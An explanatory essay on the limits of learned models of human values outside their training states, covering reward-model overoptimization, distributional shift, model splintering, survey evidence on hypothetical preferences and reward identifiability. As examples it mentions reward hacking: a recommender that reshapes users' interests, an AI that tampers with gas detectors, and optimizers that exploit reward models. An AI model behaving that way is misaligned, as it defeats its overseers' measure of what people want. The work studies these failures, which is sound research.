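# How far learned models of human values can be trusted outside the states they were trained on

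## What a learned value model is and why its agent leaves familiar states

In value learning, an artificial agent works out what people value from evidence about them instead of receiving a finished goal from its programmers. The usual reason for this approach is that people cannot write the goal down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the task to spotting a cat in a video. Hardly anyone could write a formal rule that picks out cats, but engineers can train a recognizer on labelled examples, and perhaps they could train one for good outcomes in a similar way.

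Such training produces a value model, a learned function or system that estimates how highly people would rate a state or action. A state is a situation the agent can be in or bring about, described by the features the agent can represent, such as the temperature of a room or the text of a conversation. The training evidence always comes from a limited set of states, and the agent then reaches others through its own actions.

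*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) divides the value learning problem into two tasks, knowing what people value and acting on that knowledge. Soares used contraception to show how the first can occur without the second: people understand that sex evolved for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. An AI system could likewise have an accurate model of its operators' wishes and pursue something else. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It notes that an agent with a correct objective may still behave badly, for instance because it explored too little in training. How far a learned model of values can be trusted is a question about knowing, and acting matters to it only because the agent's choices determine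 which states the model has to judge.

### Where the data come from

The oldest source is demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task and the learner looks for a value function under which that behaviour would make sense. If a driver slows before every crossing, for example, the learner looks for a way of scoring outcomes that makes slowing the good choice. The result depends on an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, because a clumsy action and an unusual preference can look the same.

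Comparisons ask less of people. Someone sees two answers, or two clips of an agent's behaviour, and picks the better one. The learner gives each item a score r and adjusts the scores until they predict the picks. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that a lead of two points for A means people should pick it about 88 percent of the time. A value model trained as a scoring function, usually on comparisons, goes by the name of reward model when developers use it to train or steer another system.

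Corrections work like unsolicited comparisons. When a person overrides an action or edits an output, the learner can infer that the new version is better than the old one. But a correction comes only when someone is watching and objects, and the absence of a correction may mean approval or inattention. Developers can also write down principles, for example that an assistant should not help people deceive others, and have a person or a language model judge sample outputs against them. Those judgements become the training data. The principle may be general, but the judgements concern particular samples, and a person or model still has to decide what "deceive" means in cases the drafters never pictured.

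Leike and colleagues preferred evaluation to demonstration because people can often judge an outcome they could not have produced. An agent trained on judgements can therefore outdo its teachers, but this also gives it more reason to enter states they have never reached.

Whatever their source, the data have a training distribution, which is the range of states they came from and how often each state appears. Frequency matters because a learner given a thousand ratings at 18 degrees and only one at 22 can learn very little about 22. States that are rare or absent in the training distribution are out of distribution.

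An agent can use the finished model to plan. It lists the available actions, predicts the state each would lead to, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Developers can also use the estimates as the reward in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever scores higher. Both methods select for a high estimate, which is a stand-in for what people would think of the outcome.

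### An agent that sets the heating

Take an agent that controls the heating in one person's flat. The person has rated her comfort at four temperatures: 2 at 16 degrees, 4 at 18, 6 at 20 and 8 at 22. The agent fits a straight line,

comfort = temperature − 14,

and the line passes through all four ratings without any error. No check against the data could find fault with it. Now let the agent choose any temperature up to 40 degrees. The line rises all the way, so the agent picks 40 and expects a comfort of 26, more than three times the highest rating in its data.

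Everyone knows what a room at 40 degrees feels like, but the four ratings don't include that knowledge. Suppose the person's actual comfort follows the line up to 24 degrees, where it reaches 10, and then falls by two points for each degree above that. This bent curve also fits the ratings perfectly, but it gives −22 at 40 degrees.

The error surfaced because of the maximizing, not the fit. The agent looks for the temperature with the highest estimate, which lies beyond the last rating. An agent that set the temperature at random between 16 and 22 degrees could use the same line for years without trouble. Soares offered a geometrical intuition for why this should be common. In linear programming, which maximizes a straight-line objective within fixed limits, the maximum lies on a corner of the permitted region (sometimes along a whole edge). He argued that the best solutions to other goals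 tend to lie at extremes for similar reasons.

The agent does not always leave familiar states. If the ratings had been 2, 6, 8 and 5, a fitted parabola would peak just below 20 degrees and the agent would stay among familiar temperatures. The outward pull is strongest where value still seems to be rising at the edge of the data, which is unfortunately also where an optimizer looks most useful.

The training data may also lack a kind of variation that nobody thought to include. Soares discussed Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Hibbard later acknowledged was flawed, to train a recognizer of happy faces, voices and gestures and have an agent maximize the happiness recognized. Almost everything in human experience that looks happy is roughly human-sized and has moral worth, so real-life examples would hardly vary in either respect. The agent could maximize recognized happiness by making huge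 numbers of small, easily made animatronics that set off the recognizer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simpler, hypothetical example for language models, in which longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training distribution. The reward model learns that longer is always better, and a system optimized against it keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such cases extremal Goodhart, after Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Because the problem doesn't appear in typical outputs, behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

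### Shift from the world and shift from the agent

Distributional shift is the general term for a mismatch between the states behind a model's data and the states the model later meets. Some of it would happen anyway. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data that then encounters snowy roads. Sotala's example concerns values more directly. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Then came aircraft, and Congress declared the airways public, a decision that the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. (New circumstances can even break the features on which a goal was defined, which Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering.)

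Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. In their example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving some users away and changing the interests of others until the remaining audience is easier to predict. In their simulation, user interests drifted earlier, faster and further when training included an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. They noted that such shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes collisions rarer, but that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. A value learner that did this would be changing the preferences it was supposed to measure.

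An agent can outperform the behaviour recorded in its training data only by acting differently. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. They attributed the resulting shift away from the data to the new states the agent visits and, more subtly, to the act of maximizing expected return.

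Small departures from familiar states can lead to larger ones even when the agent isn't maximizing anything. Levine and colleagues restated a result about an agent that learns by copying, with the correct action labelled in every recorded state. If the agent errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data and the task lasts H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is H²ε, up to a constant. One mistake can put the agent in a state unlike any in the data, where the error rate ε no longer holds, and lead to more mistakes. If people can also label the states the agent reaches, the bound falls to Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, this lowers the bound from 100 mistakes, the most the agent could make, to one.

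Maximizing makes matters worse in a specific way. A standard method, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value Q of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for the best next action:

target = r + γ · max Q(next state, next action).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the "max" can select an action because the model overrates it, even though nobody took that action in the recorded data. The overestimate then enters the target and spreads to the estimates for earlier states. The same bias towards overestimates arises in any choice of the highest among noisy estimates, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse.

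Engineers who search for new designs with a model fitted to old test results face the same difficulty. Kim (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, calls it objective hacking when a search exploits a model's inaccuracies in unseen regions, and reports that specially designed training makes models more robust there. But *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still identifies poor coverage as the key obstacle, because the data may include little from the region where the best solutions lie.

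### The region of validity and the trusted region

The region of validity is the set of states where the value model is accurate enough for the decision at hand. The trusted region is the set of states where the agent currently treats the model as accurate. The agent or its designer controls only the trusted region and wants it to match the region of validity, but cannot see where the region of validity ends.

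In the heating example the data run from 16 to 22 degrees, while the straight line is exactly right up to 24. The outcome depends on where the agent stops trusting it:

| Agent trusts the line up to, and so picks | Comfort it expects | Comfort the person has |
|---|---|---|
| 22 degrees | 8 | 8 |
| 24 degrees | 10 | 10 |
| 28 degrees | 14 | 2 |
| 40 degrees | 26 | −22 |

Whether an error in the estimate matters depends on the decision. At 25 degrees the line gives 11, but the person's comfort is 8. An agent using the line would still choose correctly between 20 and 25 degrees, because 25 is better, but it would wrongly choose 25 over 24.

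An agent that trusts its value model too much does harm, and one that trusts it too little loses a benefit. If the agent stops at 22 degrees, the person loses only two points of comfort, but in other settings the lost benefit might be a medical treatment that nobody tries. The harm can also be much more serious than an overheated room. Leike and colleagues mentioned a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients, and insisted that an agent must learn about such states without visiting them. Too little trust can be harder to detect than too much. A person soon complains about a room at 40 degrees, but an agent that never goes above 22 gets no evidence that 24 would have been better.

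### How the question took shape

Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain about its goal. According to the summary on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, Dewey argued that an agent built simply to maximize a reward signal may end up maximizing something other than what people value. He would give the agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that assign a value to each outcome) and a probability for each, given the history of interaction so far. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest average value across the pool:

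Σ P(U | history) × expected value of U after a.

In the heating example, if the straight line and the bent curve are in the pool with equal probability, the agent picks 24 degrees, because the steep losses predicted by the curve outweigh the gains predicted by the line. If the line's probability is above two thirds, the agent goes back to picking 40. The four ratings don't change the relative probabilities of the two functions, since both fit the ratings perfectly. And if the designer left the bent curve out of the pool, the uncertainty offers no protection.

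Soares argued that a safe value learner would have to notice possibly relevant dimensions on which it had no data, and ask about them. He illustrated the problem with a classic parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographers had taken the pictures with and without tanks in different weather. The pictures held back from training had the same flaw, so the test did not reveal it. Soares called identifying such gaps an open problem. He imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and that only gets around to asking whether brains matter after the programmers have lost interest.

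Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a reward model must be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it guides the agent towards good courses of action not yet tried and away from bad ones. Errors in those states can therefore lead to lost benefit or to harm. They wrote that it was "unclear what a principled solution to this problem would be". As stopgaps, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training distribution to cover every relevant case, which requires knowing which cases are relevant.

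Leike and colleagues also recommended collecting human feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model keeps up with the states the agent is reaching. In earlier experiments with Atari games, an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept increasing its predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed. But they acknowledged that this feedback is reactive, because people judge what the agent has already done.

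## Whether people have settled values about unfamiliar states

Collecting feedback while an agent trains helps only if the people giving it have values about the states they are asked to rate. The person in the heated flat did. She could have rated 40 degrees immediately if anyone had asked, so more questions would fill that gap in the data.

Suppose the agent finds a way to adjust her nerves so that she feels comfortable at any temperature. When she gave her ratings, a comfortable room and a comfortable feeling always came together, so she never had to say which she was rating. She may have no view on having the feeling without the room. If somebody asks, she will probably give an answer, but it may depend on the wording of the question or on what she read that morning. A person's value is undefined in a new state when nothing about the person settles it before anyone asks. In that case,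 more feedback produces more answers but doesn't measure a value the person already had.

If people hold a value that is missing from the training data, a value learner can ask them about it. When they have no settled value, somebody has to decide on one, and the learner needs some idea of whose decision counts and how they should reach it. People tend to answer with the same confidence in both cases, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

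### How a goal comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out in 2020 how a value can become undefined. He describes a model of the world as a set of features, a set of environments in which the model holds, and probabilities that link the features, so that knowing some helps predict others. One example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas and works well near everyday conditions.

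A refinement is a new model that covers the same environments and does better, for example by being more accurate. Van der Waals's equations refine the ideal gas law by accounting for the volume of the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. Under the ideal gas law, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" describes one situation, but in the new model it could be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, which behave slightly differently.

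Trouble starts when somebody has defined a goal on the old features. Armstrong's example is a factory that handles smooth red cubes and furry blue eggs. In a model that contains only colour, the goal is to count the red objects. A refined model also contains shape and texture, and now many goals give the same score as the old one in every old situation. Counting cubes works, and so does counting smooth objects, and so does any mixture

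a × (red objects) + b × (cubes) + c × (smooth objects), with a + b + c = 1.

While every red object is a smooth cube, it makes no difference whether the agent counts red objects, counts cubes, or uses an equal mixture of the two. If a furry blue cube then appears, the first method counts it as 0, the second as 1, and the mixture as 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine which is right. Extra detail alone would not have caused this, because if the red objects had only turned out to come in several shades, all three methods would still count the same things.

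On a strict reading of the definition, any new object would break the goal, because "Count the red objects, except for this particular one" also fits every old situation. Armstrong therefore considers only natural versions of a goal, roughly those that are simple to state, and he admits that this relies a good deal on vague words. One reader of his proposal pointed out that the simple version can be wrong. If the factory's manager keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors, the sorting machine should leave them there, even though that exception looks just like the contrived ones.

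In a later post, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman distinguished four terms. Model splintering occurs when features and concepts break down in the move from one world-model to another. Value splintering occurs when a goal or value function that depended on them breaks down as a result. Concept extrapolation carries a concept across to the new world-model, and value extrapolation does the same for a value. In one of their examples, an AI system is rewarded for low readings from detectors of some gas in the atmosphere. Low readings indicate clean air until the system learns to tamper with the detectors.

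By these definitions, no concept splinters in a room at 40 degrees, because "temperature" means the same thing there as it did at 22 and only the rating is missing. A concept does splinter in the case of the adjusted nerves. Armstrong used temperature as an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He said the old idea that "it feels hot today" has two modern successors, the physicist's quantity and the neuroscience of how heat feels. He thought concepts in physics often have only one successor, though perhaps only because physicists discarded the others.

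### Honour, happiness and an AI chief executive

Armstrong imagined Homer programming an ancient Greek computer to increase people's honour. Most people in a culture of honour would have felt sure that this value was one definite thing. The word has since come to cover reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and a code of conduct, among other things, and it is hard to see what they have in common.

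Armstrong expects the same of happiness. We picture a happy person as having friends, health, some freedom of action and a continuing sense of self. He thinks there is currently no answer to whether a being with no sense of identity would count as happy, and that people will one day choose one. But even an undefined value can exclude some things, and statues of happy people clearly do not count as happy.

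The blogger Scott Alexander made a related point in 2018 with less exotic cases. Different measures of happiness usually give similar results for ordinary lives, so it rarely matters which one someone has in mind. But they give different results for which countries are happiest. Nordic countries tend to lead in life satisfaction, while Latin American countries tend to lead in everyday positive emotion. An agent that maximizes one measure may reach a state that scores terribly on the others. Ordinary cases can't show which measure people "really" meant, because people didn't need to choose between the measures in those cases.

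Armstrong's most elaborate example is an AI chief executive that has learned from past business decisions and their effect on share prices. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. As the AI planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which are good listeners and excellent managers of their owners' social media.

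The share price has fallen to zero, but the shareholders have gained something else, and someone could try to work out how much the bears are worth to them. That value seems to exist already, even though no one has recorded it. Whether it is moral to make the bears is a harder question. Most people would reach for analogies with pets, servants or the medical use of human tissue, and Armstrong suspected that their verdict might depend on which analogy came to mind first. He felt uncomfortable himself and wanted to know whether the bears could suffer. Research could in principle answer that, but people's values are undefined on any moral question that remains once the facts are known.

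### From one imperfect model to the next

Theorists of learning often start from an ideal, such as a complete list of possible goals, and study how well a real agent approximates it. Armstrong would rather study the step from one imperfect model to the next. Nobody has written down a complete morality that engineers could implement, so there is no ideal to approximate. An agent also only needs to cope with the situations it meets. For instance, people don't have to settle the ethics of a willing slave race if nobody ever creates one.

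He also argued that an ideal learner can pass straight over the event that matters. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its observations, would handle the discovery of quantum mechanics by shifting probability from some hypotheses to others. It does the same with every observation. Nothing in the arithmetic marks the moment when a goal stated in classical terms loses its meaning, whereas an agent that watches for splintering would have a cue to be cautious or to ask people. (Experiments with image classifiers have since tried out parts of this idea.)

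But going step by step has its own danger, as Armstrong's formal work shows. Suppose the factory's agent trains on red cubes and blue eggs and can see only colour. It then moves to a wider world where colour and shape vary independently, still sees only colour, and goes on counting red objects. When it later learns to see shape, it keeps counting red objects. Each step seems natural. Yet if the agent had gone directly from the training situations to the final model, the evidence would have supported "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" equally, so the order of events determined which goal it kept. Armstrong's remedy is to compare each new model with the original training situations instead of with the agent's latest version of the goal.

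His optimism comes from human history. He told AXRP that there is no true essence of human value to discover, so theory guarantees neither success nor failure, but that people often extend their values without disaster. One of his favourite examples is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This is encouraging, but the people who call it a success hold the values it led to. Some signers of the Declaration of Independence might have said that it distorted the original concept.

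A reader raised a different objection, that Armstrong had conflated leaving the training distribution, which happens to a system, with refining a model, which a learning system does to itself. For example, if a classifier has seen only black cats and white dogs and has learned to go by colour, a white cat takes it out of distribution without changing its set of features. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since the lessons for one might apply to the other. The reader replied that one could prevent the first by watching or improving the system's surroundings, but would have to change the learning system to prevent the second. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do by itself once it suspected trouble, and in the interview he put both on a continuum from a car in a new colour to an upheaval in physics.

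The distinction between out-of-distribution states and splintered values seems worth keeping for a value learner. A state is out of distribution when it differs from the training data, but people may still have an answer about it, just as anyone can tell the learner that the white cat is a cat. A splintered value is a sign that people may not have an answer.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, added in 2018 that people have something like a training distribution too. Human judgement developed under certain conditions and may fail outside them, much as a classifier does. Great power over others can corrupt it, and so might temptations or arguments that an AI system has optimized to influence people. A learner that asks someone for guidance under those conditions could then get a firm answer that is less reliable than what the same person said the week before.

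### What people say they would pay

Economists can check fairly directly what people say about states they are only imagining. They ask some people what they would pay for a good, and have others, or the same people later, pay for it with real money. Hypothetical bias is the gap between the stated and actual payments.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, gathered 83 comparisons of hypothetical and actual values from 28 studies. They included only studies that measured willingness to pay in money and asked for both amounts by the same method. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, so people who said they would pay $13.50 would typically pay about $10. A few extreme results raised the mean to 2.60. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could find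 no pattern in the extreme ratios and warned against dismissing them as outliers.

The gap grew with the stated amount. Their simplest formula, which accounted for 83 percent of the variation, was

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × [ln(stated)]².

For a stated value of $7.18, the median in Murphy and colleagues' data, the formula predicts an actual payment of $3.89. For the mean of $26.55, it predicts $10.24. No stated value in the data exceeded $301, and for a stated value of $1 million the formula predicts an actual payment of about $7.7 million. A correction learned in one range of states can fail outside it, just as a value model can. Murphy and colleagues stressed that no theory explained the bias, so anyone who wanted to extend the correction had little to guide them.

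Later reviews make the typical error look manageable. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered 77 studies of private goods and services, with more than 20,000 observations each of hypothetical and real values. It found an average bias of 21 percent, with a larger bias for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people put effort into finding. Asking people outright did better than inferring a price from their choices among products, contrary to what many marketing researchers believed. Schmidt and Bijmolt had also expected a larger bias for innovations, because buyers are unsure how a new product will perform and how much they want it, but their summary of the results doesn't list innovation among the significant influences.

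Hypothetical answers also vary too much. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014), in an addendum to the work of Murphy and colleagues, compared the spread of values in 25 studies and found that real values spread only about 0.6 to 0.7 times as widely as hypothetical ones. Some of this difference arises because inflating every answer by the same factor also widens the spread. Still, a model trained on hypothetical answers without correction would probably overestimate how much people differ.

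Better questions reduce the bias. Murphy and colleagues looked at nine studies that had tried to correct it, for example by reminding people of their budgets, and found a median ratio of 2.66 without a correction and 1.18 with one. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), Penn and Hu drew on 131 studies and found that several techniques reduce the bias, including "cheap talk" (a script that tells people about the bias before they answer), persuading people that their answers will have consequences, and asking them afterwards how certain they are. Penn and Hu later reported in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023) that certainty questions can remove the bias completely, or even overcorrect it.

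The bias also depends on what people imagine doing. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) examined studies of how much money people would want for giving something up, and most showed no bias or a milder one. The paper's own field experiment, with containers of honey, found no significant difference between hypothetical and real answers.

This is encouraging for a value learner that has to estimate unrecorded values, because what people say they would pay is regularly related to what they actually pay, and careful questioning can bring the two closer. But Schmidt and Bijmolt noted that every method of measuring real payments needs a finished product, so nobody can make the comparison for a state that does not exist yet. All of these studies also treat the actual payment as the person's true value, which assumes that the person has one.

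### What people expect to feel

Psychologists have similarly tested how well people predict their own future emotions. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson made this, which they call affective forecasting, into a field of research. Their best-known finding is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event such as a breakup, a denied promotion or a lost election will affect us. One cause is that people focus on the event and forget what else will be going on. Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, but by less when they first thought about what else was likely to occupy them after the game. People also underestimate how quickly they adjust.

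Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from the questions they are asked. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general". Later they are asked how they feel in general, with no mention of the event. If they took the first question to be about how they would feel when thinking of the event, their predictions and later reports describe different feelings.

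To test this, the psychologists questioned students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after it. They analysed the 394 students who had a clear favourite. A random half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and the others predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. After the election, the students were randomly assigned to report either their general happiness or their happiness about the result, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who both predicted and reported their feelings about the result were accurate. The overestimates appeared when students predicted their general feelings and later reported them without any mention of the election. In a follow-up, most participants had misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected.

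Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the accompanying meta-analysis had left out many contrary studies and miscoded others. In *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine and her co-authors answered that the pattern stayed the same after they removed and recoded the disputed results. The two sides disagree more about the size and cause of the bias than about whether it exists, since Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events affect their general well-being. It is also less disputed that people can predict whether an event will feel good or bad, which they do very accurately according to *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organisation.

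A learner that asks "how would you feel about this?" is likely to get a more accurate answer than one that asks "how happy would you be?", though it may well need the answer to the second question more. Levine and colleagues described a study in which people kept electronic diaries for several days before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months afterwards, their day-to-day moods were no different from before, but when asked about the attacks they reported intense fear, sadness and anger. Neither report is mistaken, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't settle which one measures how bad the event was for these people, because that is a question about values.

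### What changes when people deliberate

Elections, exams and football games are familiar events, whereas deliberative polls come a little closer to questions on which people haven't made up their minds. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the format, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the questionnaire again. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. The participants' policy views shifted considerably compared with those of a control group that stayed at home, and Democrats and Republicans generally moved closer together.

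Christian List, Fishkin and two colleagues reported in 2013 on how people's rankings of policies changed over several such polls. The participants did not generally come to agree on the best policy, but their rankings came to fit better along a common line, such as one from left to right. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention. People's initial answers on those issues were evidently not very settled, and a learner that had recorded them before the weekend of the poll would have been out of date by the end of it.

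When people change their answers after a discussion, the facts may have helped them discover what they already valued, or they may have formed a new value during the discussion. Comparing their answers before and after can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would give similar groups different briefings, each accurate but built around a different analogy. If the groups still gave the same answers, that would suggest they already held a value that hadn't been recorded. If their answers varied with the briefing, the value was probably undefined beforehand.

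### Experiences nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even a well-informed person can't make some choices using the standard theory of rational choice. That theory tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. But some experiences teach a person what they are like in a way that nothing else could, and can also change what the person cares about. Paul uses the fanciful example of becoming a vampire to introduce the problem, then applies it to having a first child. If someone can't know what parenthood would be like for her, Paul argued, she can't assign it a value. If parenthood would also change her preferences, it is unclear whether she should use her present ones or her later ones.

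The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that the theory can treat the missing value as another uncertainty. The would-be parent averages over the values parenthood might have for her, much as Dewey's agent averages over its pool of utility functions, using probabilities based on what other parents report. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that parenthood would be worth +6 to her and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth −4, its expected value is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3. For preferences that change over time, Pettigrew proposed a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves.

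Paul's answer was partly that someone who decides by statistics about other people sets aside her own point of view on her own life. This matters a good deal to a person choosing how to live, but less to a machine estimating what people value. For the machine, Pettigrew's method looks sound as long as somebody has already had the experience. Even then, the reports come from people whom the experience has changed. Almost any new parent may say that having a child was worth it, and a vampire might say the same about becoming a vampire. For a state that nobody has entered, there are no reports, and the probabilities would have to come from somewhere else. The weights for earlier and later selves are also a difficulty, because they express a view about whose preferences matter and can't be found by surveying people who have had the experience.

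### Which new states leave people's answers usable

People's answers are most useful about states that are new to the learner but familiar to someone, such as the heated room, most consumer goods and many career choices. For these states, the learner can trust answers about whether something is good or bad more than answers about how good it is. It should ask about the particular thing rather than life in general, ask how certain people are, and adjust downward any large sums of money they give as answers. If the person concerned lacks the experience, others who have had it can help, though their standards may have changed.

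People's answers about states that nobody has entered, but where the old concepts still hold, may be just as good, though no one has been able to check. The measured errors, 21 percent or a factor of 1.35, come from goods that people could buy, and there is no sound way to extend them to these states. If the new state is close to familiar ones, the agent might let people try a little of it and then ask them again. A value learner could perhaps do some of this research itself.

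When concepts that usually go together no longer do, people's answers are better treated as proposals. One sign that their values are unsettled is that their answers change with the wording, the order of the questions or the first analogy. Another may be how they feel when they answer. A reader of Armstrong's proposal suggested that people feel torn when a value is splintering, much as they feel surprised when a model needs revision. Stable answers are weaker evidence that values are settled, because everyone's judgement might fail in the same way. People who can't rank the options can often still reject some of them, as with the statues of happy people. A learner may therefore be able to rely on people's vetoes further from its training states than it can rely on their rankings.

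People's answers are least usable when the new state has altered their judgement. For example, an agent could adjust a woman's nerves so that she rates every room a 10. For her view to count, the agent has to ask her before making the change, and not make it if she hesitates.

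## What training data can and cannot establish: identifiability and error bounds

Even if the person in the heated flat has settled values, answers every question honestly and never tires of answering, her agent can still end up with a wrong value model. Several value functions may fit all her answers and actions equally well, in which case more data won't show which is right. Or the states that would expose an error may be so rare in the data that the model looks accurate on average.

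A value function is identifiable if unlimited data could single it out. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that demonstrations generally can't do this. A reward function scores each step a person takes, and actions that are optimal under one reward function are also optimal under many others. For example, every action is optimal under a function that scores every step zero.

For a more realistic case, suppose an agent is learning the values of a woman who makes tea every morning. It could assign all the reward to drinking the tea, or move some of it to switching on the kettle. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour as long as the kettle works.

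### Changes that leave the data as they were

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of data would fail to reveal. One is potential shaping, which turns a reward into

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here Φ is any score attached to states and γ is the discount on later rewards. Entering a state adds its Φ, discounted, to a person's total reward, and leaving it subtracts the same amount. Along any path these terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so they don't change how paths from the same start rank against each other.

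Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. Suppose opening a window lets in fresh air half the time and street noise half the time, and the woman's behaviour implies an average reward of 3. Fresh air could be worth 6 and noise 0, or the other way round. The change can also assign any reward to steps that cannot happen in the training environment.

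| Data, in unlimited quantity | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The full set of best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour with random errors of a known form | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with equal Φ for all starting states, and steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of short fragments | Only steps that cannot happen |
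| Error-free comparisons of short fragments | The scale of the rewards, sometimes everything but their order and sign, and steps that cannot happen |

Comparisons contain more information when people make mistakes. Someone who always picks the better of two clips reveals only which one is better. If she errs more often when the clips are close in value, her error rate also shows how close they are. This inference requires her errors to follow the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues doubted that real people's errors do.

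Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the agent stays in the environment it learned in, because it only needs a good policy and the candidate functions may all lead to the same one.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the flat were on a busier street, where opening the window brought noise nine times in ten and fresh air the other time. The old data fit both a reward of 6 for fresh air and 0 for noise, and the reverse, but the average reward for opening the window would now be 0.6 in the first case and 5.4 in the second.

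Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger version of this. If an action's results have even slightly different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average reward, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. For example, if the chance of fresh air rather than noise rises from 50 to 51 percent, a function that scores fresh air at −5,147 and noise at 5,153 averages 3 under the old probabilities but −100 under the new ones. A learner that kept its rewards within a modest range would exclude this function, but it would have to assume that range because the data don't provide it. The theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the result of an action.

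Scoring only states and actions avoids that problem but creates another. An action's learned score may include the average Φ of the states it used to lead to, and this average is wrong once the action leads to different states. For example, an agent that has learned to assign reward to switching on the kettle will switch it on even when the heating element is broken.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the exact extent of this freedom for a person who chooses somewhat randomly but favours better actions. If π(a|s) is her probability of taking action a in state s, and λ measures her randomness, the rewards that explain her behaviour are

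reward(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state),

where v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 10 are the values of v.

A second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant, if the same reward function guides behaviour in both and actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Watching the woman with a broken kettle could show whether she cares about the switch or the tea. The calculation can be unstable, though, if the environments don't differ enough in the relevant ways. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a method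 for a learner that can choose its environments. The number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. For an ε of 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million raises log(d/ε) by 60 percent.

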